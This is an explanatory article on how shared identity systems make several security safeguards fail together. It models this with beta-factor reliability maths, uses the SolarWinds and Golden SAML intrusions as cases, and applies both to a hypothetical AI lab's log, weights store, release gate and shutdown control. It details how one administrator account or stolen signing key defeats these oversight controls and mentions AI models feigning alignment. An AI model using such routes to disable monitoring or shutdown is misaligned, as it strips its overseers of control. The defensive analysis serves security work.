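# Shared identity and access management as a common point of failure across safeguards

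## What does it mean for several safeguards to share one root of authority?

Identity and access management is the part of computer security that determines who may use a system and what they may do there. It covers passwords and login pages, the directory of an organisation's staff, the groups and roles that carry permissions, and the administrators who can change all of these. Most other safeguards depend on it. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, detect or stop misuse of a system, such as a log of what people did, an access control that keeps most people out, a release approval or an emergency shutdown. Organisations with something valuable to protect use several at once because they expect that an intruder or dishonest insider who gets past one will still face the next.

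That reasoning only works if the safeguards can fail separately. Often they can't, because they all rely on the same person, role, key or system without further checks. This is called a root of authority. Whoever controls it can change or defeat every safeguard that relies on it, so if four safeguards share one root, capturing it can make all four fail together (engineers call this a common-mode failure). The shared root is usually somewhere in the login system, so it helps to know what happens when somebody logs in.

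### One login, step by step

Take an employee who opens her company's expenses application on a Monday morning.

1. The application holds no password for her. It sends her browser to the company's identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and vouches for that user to other systems.
2. The identity provider checks her, typically with a password and a second factor such as a code on her phone or a small hardware key.
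3. The identity provider issues a token: a signed digital statement that its bearer is this employee, with these rights. The token names its issuer and the application it is for. The signature comes from a signing key, a secret that only the identity provider should have.
4. Her browser hands the token to the application, which checks that the signature is genuine, that the token is meant for it, and that nobody has already used it there.
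5. The application opens a session and gives her browser a session token, which the browser presents with every click so that she need not log in again for each page. Some session tokens are only long random strings that the application looks up, but they work the same way: whoever holds one is, for the application's purposes, her.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards body NIST, sets out this procedure for federal agencies. It calls the token an assertion and the application a relying party, and it requires the checks in step 4. Those checks all concern the token, and the application never checks the employee. It takes no part in the login, so it depends on the identity provider to report whether she typed a password alone or also used a hardware key. If the identity provider authenticates the wrong person, the token is still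 genuine and every check still passes. This division of labour is deliberate, and under NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, the agreement that connects the two systems includes the application's reliance on the identity provider to authenticate people and describe them accurately.

An hour later the same employee opens the company's code repository. The identity provider still has her Monday login on file, so it issues a second token without asking for her password. This is single sign-on, in which one login at the identity provider opens many applications. With it, staff have fewer passwords to reuse or lose, and the company can close a departing employee's account in one place. CERT NZ's *Configuring central identity providers*, guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency response team, adds that a company can use the central service to enforce a second factor on applications that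 could not otherwise support one. It also warns that each system linked to the identity provider is another that a compromised account can reach, and recommends weighing each connection individually.

A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen account because an intruder can use it to sign tokens as any legitimate user the login system serves. The US National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) reported intruders who had stolen such keys. It was written as the SolarWinds intrusions were coming to light, in which tampered software gave attackers initial access that in some cases led to cloud systems. According to the report, the security of login protocols depends directly on the components that authenticate people, assign privileges and sign tokens, and compromising any one of these is enough to abuse the whole system. The report did not blame the design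 of the protocols. A root of authority can therefore lie in at least three places, including the signing key.

### Tenants, administrators and the control plane

Most companies rent their identity provider. Microsoft sells one as Entra ID, and Okta is a large competitor. Each customer has a tenant, its own separate space inside the shared service, and appoints administrators to run it. Administrators hold roles, which are bundles of permissions. Entra ID has more than a hundred built-in roles, from Printer Technician up to Global Administrator. A Global Administrator can manage every aspect of the tenant and of the Microsoft services that rely on it, and can reset the password of any user, including other administrators. The person who signs the company up becomes the first Global Administrator.

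Software also has to log in. A nightly backup job or a program that copies a trained model to a server uses a service account, which is an account for software rather than for a person. These accounts often have standing permissions that nobody renews, and no human user is there to notice a strange login. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* now includes AI agents with their own identities among the things that need such access.

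The control plane sits above the applications and consists of the console and interfaces through which people and programs configure a cloud system. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, contrasts it with the data plane, where the work happens. Starting a server or creating a storage area is a control-plane action, while running the server or reading a file from the storage area happens in the data plane. The permission system has its own control plane, which AWS's *Appendix A* describes as including creating roles, attaching permissions to them, changing passwords, and changing the outside identity provider that a customer's account trusts. An administrator who can change which identity provider a system trusts could switch it to a different provider without attacking the current one.

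Microsoft uses "control plane" for the part that enforces access decisions and calls most of the rest the management plane, while Amazon's wider sense covers both. Microsoft still counts any system that can manage or broker access to powerful roles as control plane, whatever its official purpose, and gives automation scripts and highly privileged service accounts as examples. A forgotten script can therefore be a root of authority for safeguards its author didn't know about.

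### Four safeguards in one company

A hypothetical AI company has one valuable model and four safeguards around it. A log records every use of the model. An access control limits who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run it elsewhere. A deployment gate blocks the release of each new version until a reviewer approves it. A shutdown control lets a duty engineer stop the running system. As is common, all four safeguards accept logins from one identity provider, run by one administrator in the IT department.

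| Safeguard | Operates it | Configures it | Grants rights over it | Recovers lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of model use | Monitoring analysts | Head of security | Identity administrator | Identity administrator |
| Access control on weights | Weights custodians | Head of infrastructure | Identity administrator | Identity administrator |
| Deployment gate | Release reviewers | Head of safety testing | Identity administrator | Identity administrator |
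| Shutdown control | Duty engineers | Head of operations | Identity administrator | Identity administrator |

The last two columns contain only one name, but an organisation chart shows roughly the first three, with four safeguards under four department heads and different staff in each. Someone inspecting the chart would therefore conclude that a thief needs help from several departments.

Suppose the identity administrator turns dishonest, or an intruder takes over his account. The head of security owns the log, so whoever controls the account can reset her password, replace her second factor and sign in as her. That person can then make any change to the log that she could, in her name. Getting access to the weights is easier, because the storage system admits anyone in a directory group with a name such as "weights custodians", and the same person can add themselves to that group.

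The gate enforces its rule against approving one's own release by comparing accounts, so it does not reliably stop a lone insider who controls the identity system. He can submit a release from his own account, take over a reviewer's account, and approve the release from there. The gate then records two different names for one person's work. He can also disable the duty engineers' accounts, which leaves the shutdown control working but inaccessible to the people who would use it.

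All of this would leave visible signs. The head of security would find that her password no longer worked, and a reviewer might notice an approval he never gave. So the four safeguards still do something to deter an administrator who fears being caught, but much less to deter an intruder who is using the administrator's account and needs it for only an afternoon.

How realistic is it that one role can do all this? For the top role in Entra ID the answer is in Microsoft's documentation, but the lesser roles are more instructive. A company's head of security may run the log and still hold no administrative role in the directory, in which case the directory treats her as an ordinary user. Microsoft lists six roles that can reset an ordinary user's password, among them Helpdesk Administrator and Password Administrator. By contrast, only two roles can reset a Global Administrator's. The strength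 of the protection follows a person's rank in the directory, and the directory holds no information about what she guards elsewhere. (A password reset alone would not get past her second factor, but four of the six roles have wider powers, and one of them, Authentication Administrator, exists to set and reset login methods for people without administrative roles.)

Groups can also give administrators unexpected authority. According to Microsoft, the Exchange Administrator, who manages the company's email, can change the membership of its Microsoft 365 groups, except those that the company has made eligible to hold directory roles. If membership in a group that this administrator can change gave access to the model's weights, the administrator would be a root of authority for the weights, and a chart of who controls them would probably omit that connection.

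Microsoft's cloud also has two systems that are only partly separate. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains that the directory and the customer's cloud resources (servers, storage and so on) are "secured independently", so a role in one does not by itself give access to the other. But a Global Administrator of the directory can give himself access to all of the cloud resources. In the 2024 version of the document, the record of this went to a separate directory-level log and not to the standard activity log, where a colleague would probably look first. Many companies let administrators activate the top role only for short periods, but this limits the damage only partly, because the access an administrator gives himself this way remains after the role expires, until he or someone else removes it.

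Microsoft recommends fewer than five Global Administrators per organisation, which is sensible because each one is a target. But a company that follows this advice may still have four people who could each do everything in the story above alone.

### Four kinds of power over a safeguard

The columns of the table separate powers that people tend to lump together as "access".

Operating a safeguard means using it for its purpose, such as reading the log, approving a release or pressing the stop button. Configuring it means changing how it behaves, for instance how long the log keeps its records or which tests a model must pass before release. Granting is the power to decide who may operate or configure it. Recovery is the power to restore lost access by resetting a password, replacing a lost hardware key or opening an emergency account. An emergency account is a highly privileged account the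 company keeps outside normal login in case normal login fails.

Someone who holds one of these powers can use it to gain the ones before it. A person who can grant rights can give themselves the right to configure, and a person who can recover an account can take over that account. The weaker powers don't lead to the stronger ones in this way, so an analyst who can read a log can't use that access to appoint other analysts. A review that covers only who can use a safeguard or change its settings therefore misses the two stronger powers, granting rights and recovering accounts.

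There is some evidence that this happens in practice. TechRadar's *Why account recovery is now the weakest link in security* argues that companies have strengthened login security while attackers have moved on to account recovery. It describes an intruder who got in by phoning a help desk and then spent three weeks inside a company's financial systems. This is an opinion article in the trade press, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. The way these systems work gives better reasons to expect the oversight.

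The power to grant access is easy to miss because it is usually managed in a different system from the safeguard. The head of infrastructure who opens the settings of the weights store sees that the custodians' group has access, and perhaps the names of its eight members. These settings are accurate, but they don't show who can grant access by editing the group, because that permission is set in the directory, which the IT department runs.

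Account recovery is even harder to detect, because it leaves every membership list unchanged. If an administrator takes over a reviewer's account by resetting its password, an auditor who compared the June and July lists of reviewers would find no difference. Companies also tend to treat password resets as customer service and judge the help desk on how quickly and politely it handles them.

Account recovery has to work without the owner's cooperation, because people forget passwords, lose phones, resign and die. Microsoft does not let a Global Administrator remove their own assignment, and says this is to stop an organisation from ending up with no Global Administrator. The first reason it lists for the power to reach all of a customer's cloud resources is to regain access that a user has lost. No company could responsibly abolish recovery, but the resulting power is a standing exception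 to every rule about who may do what. Microsoft warns that attackers who obtain privileged access can "undermine the very mechanisms designed to detect and stop them".

A partial remedy already exists for individual applications. At the highest of their three assurance levels, Temoshok and colleagues require the application to do its own check as well as accept the token, so the employee must also prove to the application that she holds, for example, a particular hardware key. They intend this partly as protection against a compromised identity provider. In the invented company, it would stop the administrator from approving a release as the reviewer, because resetting the reviewer's login would not give him the reviewer's key. The protection would fail if the administrator were also the person who registers a new key when a reviewer reports the old one lost.

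## How much protection is lost when several layers depend on one thing?

The identity administrator in the invented company can defeat all four of its safeguards, so together they provide less protection than they appear to. Reliability engineers faced the same problem in aircraft and nuclear power stations long before companies had single sign-on, and they developed a simple way to quantify the loss.

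### Common-mode failures, cascades and single points of failure

A common-mode failure can only happen in a system with redundancy, meaning one with several parts where one would be enough. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration disrupted all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

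In a cascade, by contrast, each failure causes the next. In the invented company, an intruder on a monitoring analyst's laptop might find a password there that opens the weights store. A defender can stop a cascade by breaking any link in it, for example by keeping that password off laptops. This would not help against the identity administrator, because the log and the weights store have no link between them to break, and each fails separately because of the same account.

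A single point of failure is a part with no backup. A shared root of authority is, in effect, a single point of failure, but it is easier to miss than having only one safeguard because the safeguards that depend on it seem to back each other up.

Real intrusions often combine cascading and common-mode failures. An intruder may need a series of small steps, each enabling the next, to take over the administrator's account, and the common-mode failure begins once the intruder controls it.

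### The beta-factor model

Nuclear power stations carry spare pumps, valves and generators, so their engineers had good reason to ask when the spares would fail along with the originals. In their teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe the nuclear industry as a leader in this work. They date the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

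Analysts first decide which components to group together because one cause could make them all fail. According to a report from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, these components usually share something, such as their job, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. By most of those tests, the invented company's safeguards would seem not to belong in one group, because a log, a storage permission, an approval rule and a stop button do different jobs and may come from different suppliers. The closest match is maintenance, since one person looks after the logins for all four.

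The beta-factor model is the simplest way to turn such a group into a number. Engineers call each redundant component a channel. Let Q be the chance that a given channel fails, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause shared by every channel. With n channels, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term covers a shared cause that disables every channel at once. The second covers n separate failures that happen to coincide. Adding channels shrinks the second term very quickly but doesn't change the first, so with three or more channels the first term usually makes up almost the entire total. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, leaves multiple independent failures out of the calculation.

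### Three safeguards, worked through

Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 1 time in 100, and that an intruder succeeds only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chances multiply, and all three fail 1 time in a million.

Now suppose all three safeguards also depend on one root of authority, which is compromised 1 time in 200. When it is, all three fail together. Otherwise, they all fail only if each fails separately, which adds about 1 in a million. The total probability that all three fail is 0.005001, or about 1 in 200, which is about 5,000 times higher than if they were independent.

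In a third arrangement there is no separate root, but 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The independent part is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, which is less than 1 in a million and adds almost nothing.

| Arrangement | Chance that all three fail | Same, with each safeguard ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
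| Shared root that fails 1 time in 200 | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 200 |
| No separate root, β of 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

With a shared root, making every safeguard ten times better lowers the overall risk by only about one part in 5,000, while halving the chance of losing the root halves it. Making the safeguards ten times better does help in the beta-factor row, but only because shared failures in that model shrink in proportion to all the others. That may be a fair assumption for pumps from a factory that has raised its standards, but it is a poor one for a login system that stayed the same while the safeguards improved. The middle row is therefore the better guide for shared identity systems.

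The extra layers add little protection when they share a root. One safeguard alone fails about 1.5% of the time, two fail together about 0.51% of the time, and three about 0.5001%. Going from one safeguard to three therefore cuts the risk by a factor of three, whereas it would cut the risk by a factor of 10,000 if the safeguards were independent.

If just one in every 10,000 of a safeguard's failures has a cause that also disables the other two, the chance of losing all three doubles, from one in a million to two in a million.

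These inputs are made up, and the model is crude even with real data. It assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, but a badly trained maintenance crew might ruin only two pumps out of three. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe more elaborate models that allow for partial failures. The NRC's report warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling could lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure by enough to affect decisions.

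### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

One remedy is to have different people build each layer, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the next. Software engineers had already tried this with N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed. The predicted gains assumed that the versions would fail independently, which nobody had rigorously tested.

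Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases, a different 200 for each program, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

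Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others remembered only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes.

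Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years after first presenting the result, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quoting the objections one by one.

The critics cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams produced 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voting system breaks when several versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused failures on the same input looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. They found no sign that the Los Angeles study had tested for independence.

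The critics also called the experiment a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. They said the problem was too small to allow real variety, since its specification ran to 6 pages and theirs to 64. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, a lower rate than any published from the Los Angeles experiments. They said the other specification was longer because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which leaves less room for variety.

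Knight and Leveson's reply is a fair answer on quality and variety, but it doesn't test the critics' main conjecture, that a stricter process would have removed the shared faults. They said only that no experiment had shown this. They conceded that every study, including their own, had used students, and they claimed only that independence failed for one small problem. The best outside support came from a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which they reported had reached the same conclusion. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes that study, and Knight and Kelly are both among its authors.

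Redundancy still helped in the 1986 experiment. Three programs voting together failed on average 4 times in 100,000, about 18 times less often than one program alone. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have failed several hundred times less often than one program alone.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Having the programs vote in groups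 of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program that the others could outvote.

Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether methods for making AI systems safe share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. These share almost all their weaknesses, since the last two are open to the same six conditions and the first is open to five of those. Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument, not experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent about whether deception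 defeats one of the seven techniques. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. They found that a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. Neither analysis covers a shared administrator, which would be a further common cause of failure.

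### What the sums leave out

All these calculations treat failures as random, which suits machines that wear out but not intruders or dishonest insiders, who choose where to strike. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, three programs voting together rarely failed on random radar data. But someone who knew the programs' faults and could choose the data could make the vote fail every time by picking a case that two of the three got wrong.

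A deliberate attacker also links safeguards that have no component in common. The same person works on all of them, learns from one how the next is likely to behave, and can wait a month and try again. It isn't clear what a failure rate of "1 time in 200" would mean here, since it could be per year, per attempt or per intruder. Engineers get failure rates for pumps by counting failed pumps, but a company whose administrator has never been dishonest has no failures to count. The company also couldn't show by testing that its safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

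These calculations can also overstate the risk, because an intruder may not know that the safeguards share a root, or may be too afraid of discovery to use it. Even so, if control of the root is enough to defeat every safeguard, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance that someone gains control of the root and uses it to do so.

### The smallest disabling set

Another measure, the smallest disabling set, needs no probabilities. It is the smallest group of people, roles, keys or companies that could together defeat every safeguard. To find it, an organisation lists, for each safeguard, which of these could defeat it alone by operating it, configuring it, granting rights over it or recovering access to it. It then looks for the smallest group that includes at least one entry from every list.

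For the invented company the lists are short.

| Safeguard | Who could defeat it alone |
|---|---|
| Log of model use | Head of security; identity administrator |
| Access control on weights | Any weights custodian; head of infrastructure; identity administrator |
| Deployment gate | Head of safety testing; identity administrator |
| Shutdown control | Head of operations; identity administrator |

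The release reviewers are missing from the third list because the gate stops them from approving their own releases. The identity administrator is on all four lists, so he could defeat all four safeguards alone. Nobody else is on more than one list, so without him it would take four people, as one would expect from the organisation chart.

The number of such sets matters too. If the company appoints a second identity administrator to cover holidays, the smallest disabling set still has one member, but two people could now each disable every layer alone. Quorum approval, which requires several named people to consent to an action, makes the smallest set larger.

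The answer also depends on what an intruder wants. A thief who wants to steal the weights unnoticed can ignore the gate and the shutdown control. Even without the identity administrator's help, the theft takes only two people, a custodian to copy the weights and the head of security to alter the log. A company would do better to work out the set of people needed for each threat separately than to rely on one figure for all of them.

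Counting people doesn't measure how hard each one is to corrupt or impersonate. One administrator who uses a hardware key and a dedicated computer may be a harder target than three careless department heads. Two people may also be counted separately even though a single manager could order both to act.

The count is reliable only if the lists are complete. Suppose the company removed the identity administrator from all four lists but overlooked an old script with the same permissions. It would calculate that an intruder needed to control four people, when controlling the script would still be enough.

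## How did the SolarWinds intruders use one signing key to enter many systems?

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks for businesses and government agencies. In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor into customers' networks in an Orion update. They then took over some victims' login systems and used them to reach email and files in the cloud. According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, on April 15, 2021. Russia had denied any connection when the intrusion came to light, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters.

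The intruders exploited two sources of authority. The first was the system SolarWinds used to build its software, because customers accepted any software it produced under SolarWinds' signature. The second was the victim's own signing key, because every application connected to the victim's identity provider accepted tokens signed with it. The intruders had to steal a key from each organisation separately, but could then use it to enter all the applications that accepted it.

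### A tampered update with a valid signature

A software maker signs its releases much as an identity provider signs tokens, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing a release. A valid signature shows that the release came from the maker and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that it matches what the maker's programmers wrote.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders inserted a backdoor into Orion in the automated build system, which turns source code into a finished program, without altering the source code itself. SolarWinds then signed the result as its own. A programmer reviewing the source code would have found nothing wrong, and a customer checking the update would have found a genuine signature, because neither check covered the build system.

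SolarWinds found signs that the intruders had access to its development and email systems at least nine months before October 2019, when they did a trial run of inserting code into Orion. The real backdoor went out in versions released between March and June 2020. SolarWinds could not establish how the intruders first got in, but thought the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or tricking an employee.

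The intruders exploited only a small fraction of the customers that received the update. SolarWinds told US financial regulators that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 may have installed a tampered version (Krebs on Security, 2020). Two months later, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, put the downloads at roughly 18,000 and said the intruders had compromised 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). Many of the companies made technology that could be used for further intrusions.

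SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. The company stood to benefit from a low number, and inferred this one from a sample of the internet address lookups that affected servers had made. Neuberger thought the government might find more victims, but even her higher count is only about 0.6% of the downloads.

Most of the other customers escaped because the intruders did not pursue them. But some never installed the update they had downloaded, and others ran Orion on a server with no internet access, so the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Cutting off internet access worked as a safeguard because it did not depend on SolarWinds' signature.

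SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed. This directly addresses what happened in 2020, but it would not catch a change to the source code, because all three environments would build the same altered version. The credentials are also only independent if no single administrator can reset all of them.

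### What a stolen signing key allows

In 2020 many large organisations still ran an identity provider on their own servers, often Microsoft's federation server, AD FS, and used it to log staff in to cloud services as well. The provider's signing key has two halves. The secret half makes signatures, and the public half can only check them. According to Google Cloud, an administrator sets up the connection to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online email and office service, by giving it the public half. Microsoft 365 then uses that half to check whether a token is genuine.

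An intruder who copies the secret half of the signing key can write and sign a token without involving the identity provider. In the example of the employee opening her expenses application, the forged token enters at step 4 of the five-step login, where the application checks the signature. The signature is correct, so the application opens a session.

The intruder bypassed the identity provider, which would have asked for a password and a second factor. The application can't detect that the second factor is missing. The identity provider's access policies, such as refusing unfamiliar laptops, never run either. If the application enforces a policy, such as admitting only finance managers to the payroll, the intruder writes a finance manager's name or role into the token.

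Even if a company bought its password system, second factor and policy software from three different suppliers, one stolen signing key would defeat all three, making this a common-mode failure rather than a cascade.

Reiner (2017), in *Golden SAML*, had described the technique three years earlier for the security company CyberArk. SAML is a widely used standard format for login tokens, and "golden" comes from the "golden ticket", an older way of forging logins inside Windows networks. According to Reiner, whoever holds the signing key can forge tokens from outside the victim's network and choose the user, the permissions and how long the token stays valid. In some cases the user need not exist in the application. The one obstacle he reported was that Amazon's cloud rejected tokens more than five minutes old, but an intruder with the key can sign a new one at any time.

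Reiner stressed that the technique exploits no flaw in SAML or any vendor's product. An application that accepts a forged token is working as designed, so vendors had nothing to patch. He advised companies to restrict and monitor access to the login server's account and to replace the signing key regularly.

The public record does not show how common the forgery was in this operation. The NSA wrote in its December 2020 advisory only that "in some cases" actors had stolen keys, and the counts from SolarWinds and the White House don't separate victims who lost a signing key from those who lost only files or passwords. Neuberger said, though, that the intruders focused on "the identity part of the network, which is the hardest to clean up."

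### Adding a key instead of stealing one

The obvious defence is to make the secret half of the key impossible to copy by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) recommends one for federation servers. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* reports that NIST considers signing keys the most critical element of token security.

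When the intruders could not get the signing key, they tried to gain enough administrative power in the victim's cloud tenant to add their own key to those it trusted, according to the full NSA advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. Schneier on Security's *SVR Attacks on Microsoft 365* (2021) quotes FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, on a similar method in which the intruders changed the tenant's settings so that it trusted an additional identity provider.

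Storing the old key in protected hardware doesn't stop an intruder who can edit the cloud service's list of trusted keys. The service accepts tokens signed with any key on that list, so the intruder can add a new key and sign tokens with the same authority as someone who holds the old one.

The advisory also describes a route that needs no forged token. An intruder who has taken over a Global Administrator's account can add login credentials to a cloud service account and use its existing permissions to read email. The NSA noted that other ways of reading the email would be harder or more likely to attract attention.

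| Route | What the intruder must control | Does hardware protection of the signing key stop it? | What the victim must undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the signing key | The login server | Yes | Replace the key everywhere |
| Add a trusted key or identity provider | A powerful role in the cloud tenant | No | Remove the added entry |
| Add credentials to a service account | A Global Administrator's account | No | Remove the added credentials |

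The "yes" in the table needs a qualification. The hardware stops an intruder from extracting the key, but an intruder who controls the login server may still be able to use the device to sign forged tokens until the victim removes their access.

A company with an ordinary login server and a cloud tenant has at least two smallest disabling sets of one member each, the login server and a tenant administrator. Buying the hardware makes the login server much harder to exploit but doesn't reduce the risk from the administrator.

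### Comparing two logs

A forged login bypasses the identity provider, so the provider's log has no entry for it. The application's log has an entry that looks normal. Mathew writes that Microsoft's cloud records an accepted forgery as a standard login through the company's identity provider. Neither log alone reveals the forgery, so a defender has to compare them.

If the expenses application records a login by the finance director but the identity provider has no record of issuing her a token for it, either a log entry is missing or somebody else made the token. Application logins have to be compared with the identity provider's records of tokens issued, not passwords entered, because under single sign-on, entering a password once can lead to many tokens.

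In *SAML Certificate Security*, published soon after the NSA's warning, Rogers also advised Okta's customers to compare the identity provider's log with their applications' logs. Okta sells an identity service and used the occasion to recommend it, but Mathew, who works for a Google-owned security firm, reached the same conclusion independently of Okta's marketing.

In practice the comparison takes work. The company must collect logs from every application that accepts the tokens, keep them for long enough, and know what normal use looks like. Any gap in the identity provider's log will look like a forgery, so poor record-keeping produces false alarms. An intruder who still controls the login server might also be able to write a matching entry there. (Certificate authorities now publish the certificates they issue, so that outsiders can look for ones that should not exist, but a company's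 identity provider keeps its record of tokens to itself.)

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies had preserved data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence investigators could collect on the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion and a separate one involving Microsoft's Exchange email software. Investigators can compare two logs only for the period that both cover, and Stubbs and Satter reported that the SolarWinds intruders had gone unnoticed for almost nine months.

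### How FireEye noticed

According to the Belfer Center, FireEye was the first to notice the intrusion, when it found intruders in its own network. Krebs on Security reported that FireEye announced the theft of about 300 of its software tools five days before SolarWinds disclosed the tampering. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Treasury, Commerce Depts. Hacked Through SolarWinds Compromise* (2020) reported that FireEye then published an analysis of the Orion backdoor and described victims in government, consulting, technology, telecoms and the extractive industries across four regions.

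Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, said on CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2021 that security staff discovered the intruders after noticing, while looking at an employee's login, that he had two phones registered for his second factor. A staff member called to ask whether he had registered the second phone, and he said no.

The login system's records looked normal. They listed two phones for one employee, as they would have if he had bought a new one. The check worked because a staff member asked the employee himself about the second phone, through a channel the intruders didn't control. It also caught the intruders when they added a new way to log in.

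FireEye caught the intruders using an ordinary account by calling an employee about a new phone, not by checking the signed update or comparing logs. It found the backdoor while working out how they had got in. This is one case, at a company whose business is investigating intrusions, so it is weak evidence of how often such a call would work elsewhere. If the employee had recently bought a phone, or the analyst had assumed so, the operation would probably have run for longer.

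### Replacing keys instead of passwords

After most account thefts, a company resets passwords. Reiner pointed out that this doesn't stop forged tokens, because the application never asks for a password. The victim has to replace the signing key and ensure that every application stops accepting the old one. Mathew notes that a stolen key affects every application that accepts the server's tokens, not only Microsoft's, so a company that secures its Microsoft tenant but forgets its payroll supplier leaves its payroll system exposed.

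The victim has to remove the intruder from the login server before replacing the key, because otherwise the new key is as exposed as the old one. Mathew advises treating the key as stolen whenever an intruder has had full control of that server. The victim also has to look for anything the intruders added, since replacing the old key does not remove an additional key that they put on the list. Rogers told customers to search for unexpected trust relationships in Microsoft's cloud and to review the accounts of administrators who manage single sign-on. Sessions already opened with forged tokens may also continue until they expire or somebody ends them.

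Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful, but it depends on good administration. Reiner wrote in 2017 that the key did not renew automatically. Mathew describes an automatic renewal setting in Microsoft's server, which some companies turn off to replace keys by hand. At one such company, he found that the server's database still listed an expired key while the server was signing with a newer one. An administrator who checked only the database would have misidentified the key in use.

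### The same weakness in 2026

Microsoft's federation server stores its signing keys encrypted and keeps what is needed to decrypt them in a container in the directory of the organization running the server. In July 2026 Microsoft disclosed that permissions on this container could be too broad. Microsoft's support article *CVE-2026-56155* (2026) explains that an attacker who can read the container can decrypt the signing keys. The article applies to versions of Windows Server from 2012 to 2025.

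The accompanying advisory, Microsoft's *Active Directory Federation Services Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as already exploited when Microsoft published it on July 14. It rates the flaw "Important", with a severity of 7.8 out of 10, and says an attacker who already has some authorised access can use it to gain administrator privileges. The advisory doesn't mention forged tokens or give a number of victims. It is good evidence that attackers were still finding ways to gain power over these servers more than five years after the NSA's warning, but it provides no evidence that anyone had repeated the SolarWinds operation.

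Microsoft's July update detected the unsafe permissions and let administrators choose to correct them. The update of October 13, 2026 makes the correction automatic unless a company opts out. After the correction, two groups of senior directory administrators, the operating system's account and the login service's account can still read the container. This list is sensible and may be much shorter than before. But an intruder who captures any one of these accounts can still reach the keys, so one account is still enough to defeat the safeguards on everything behind the server.

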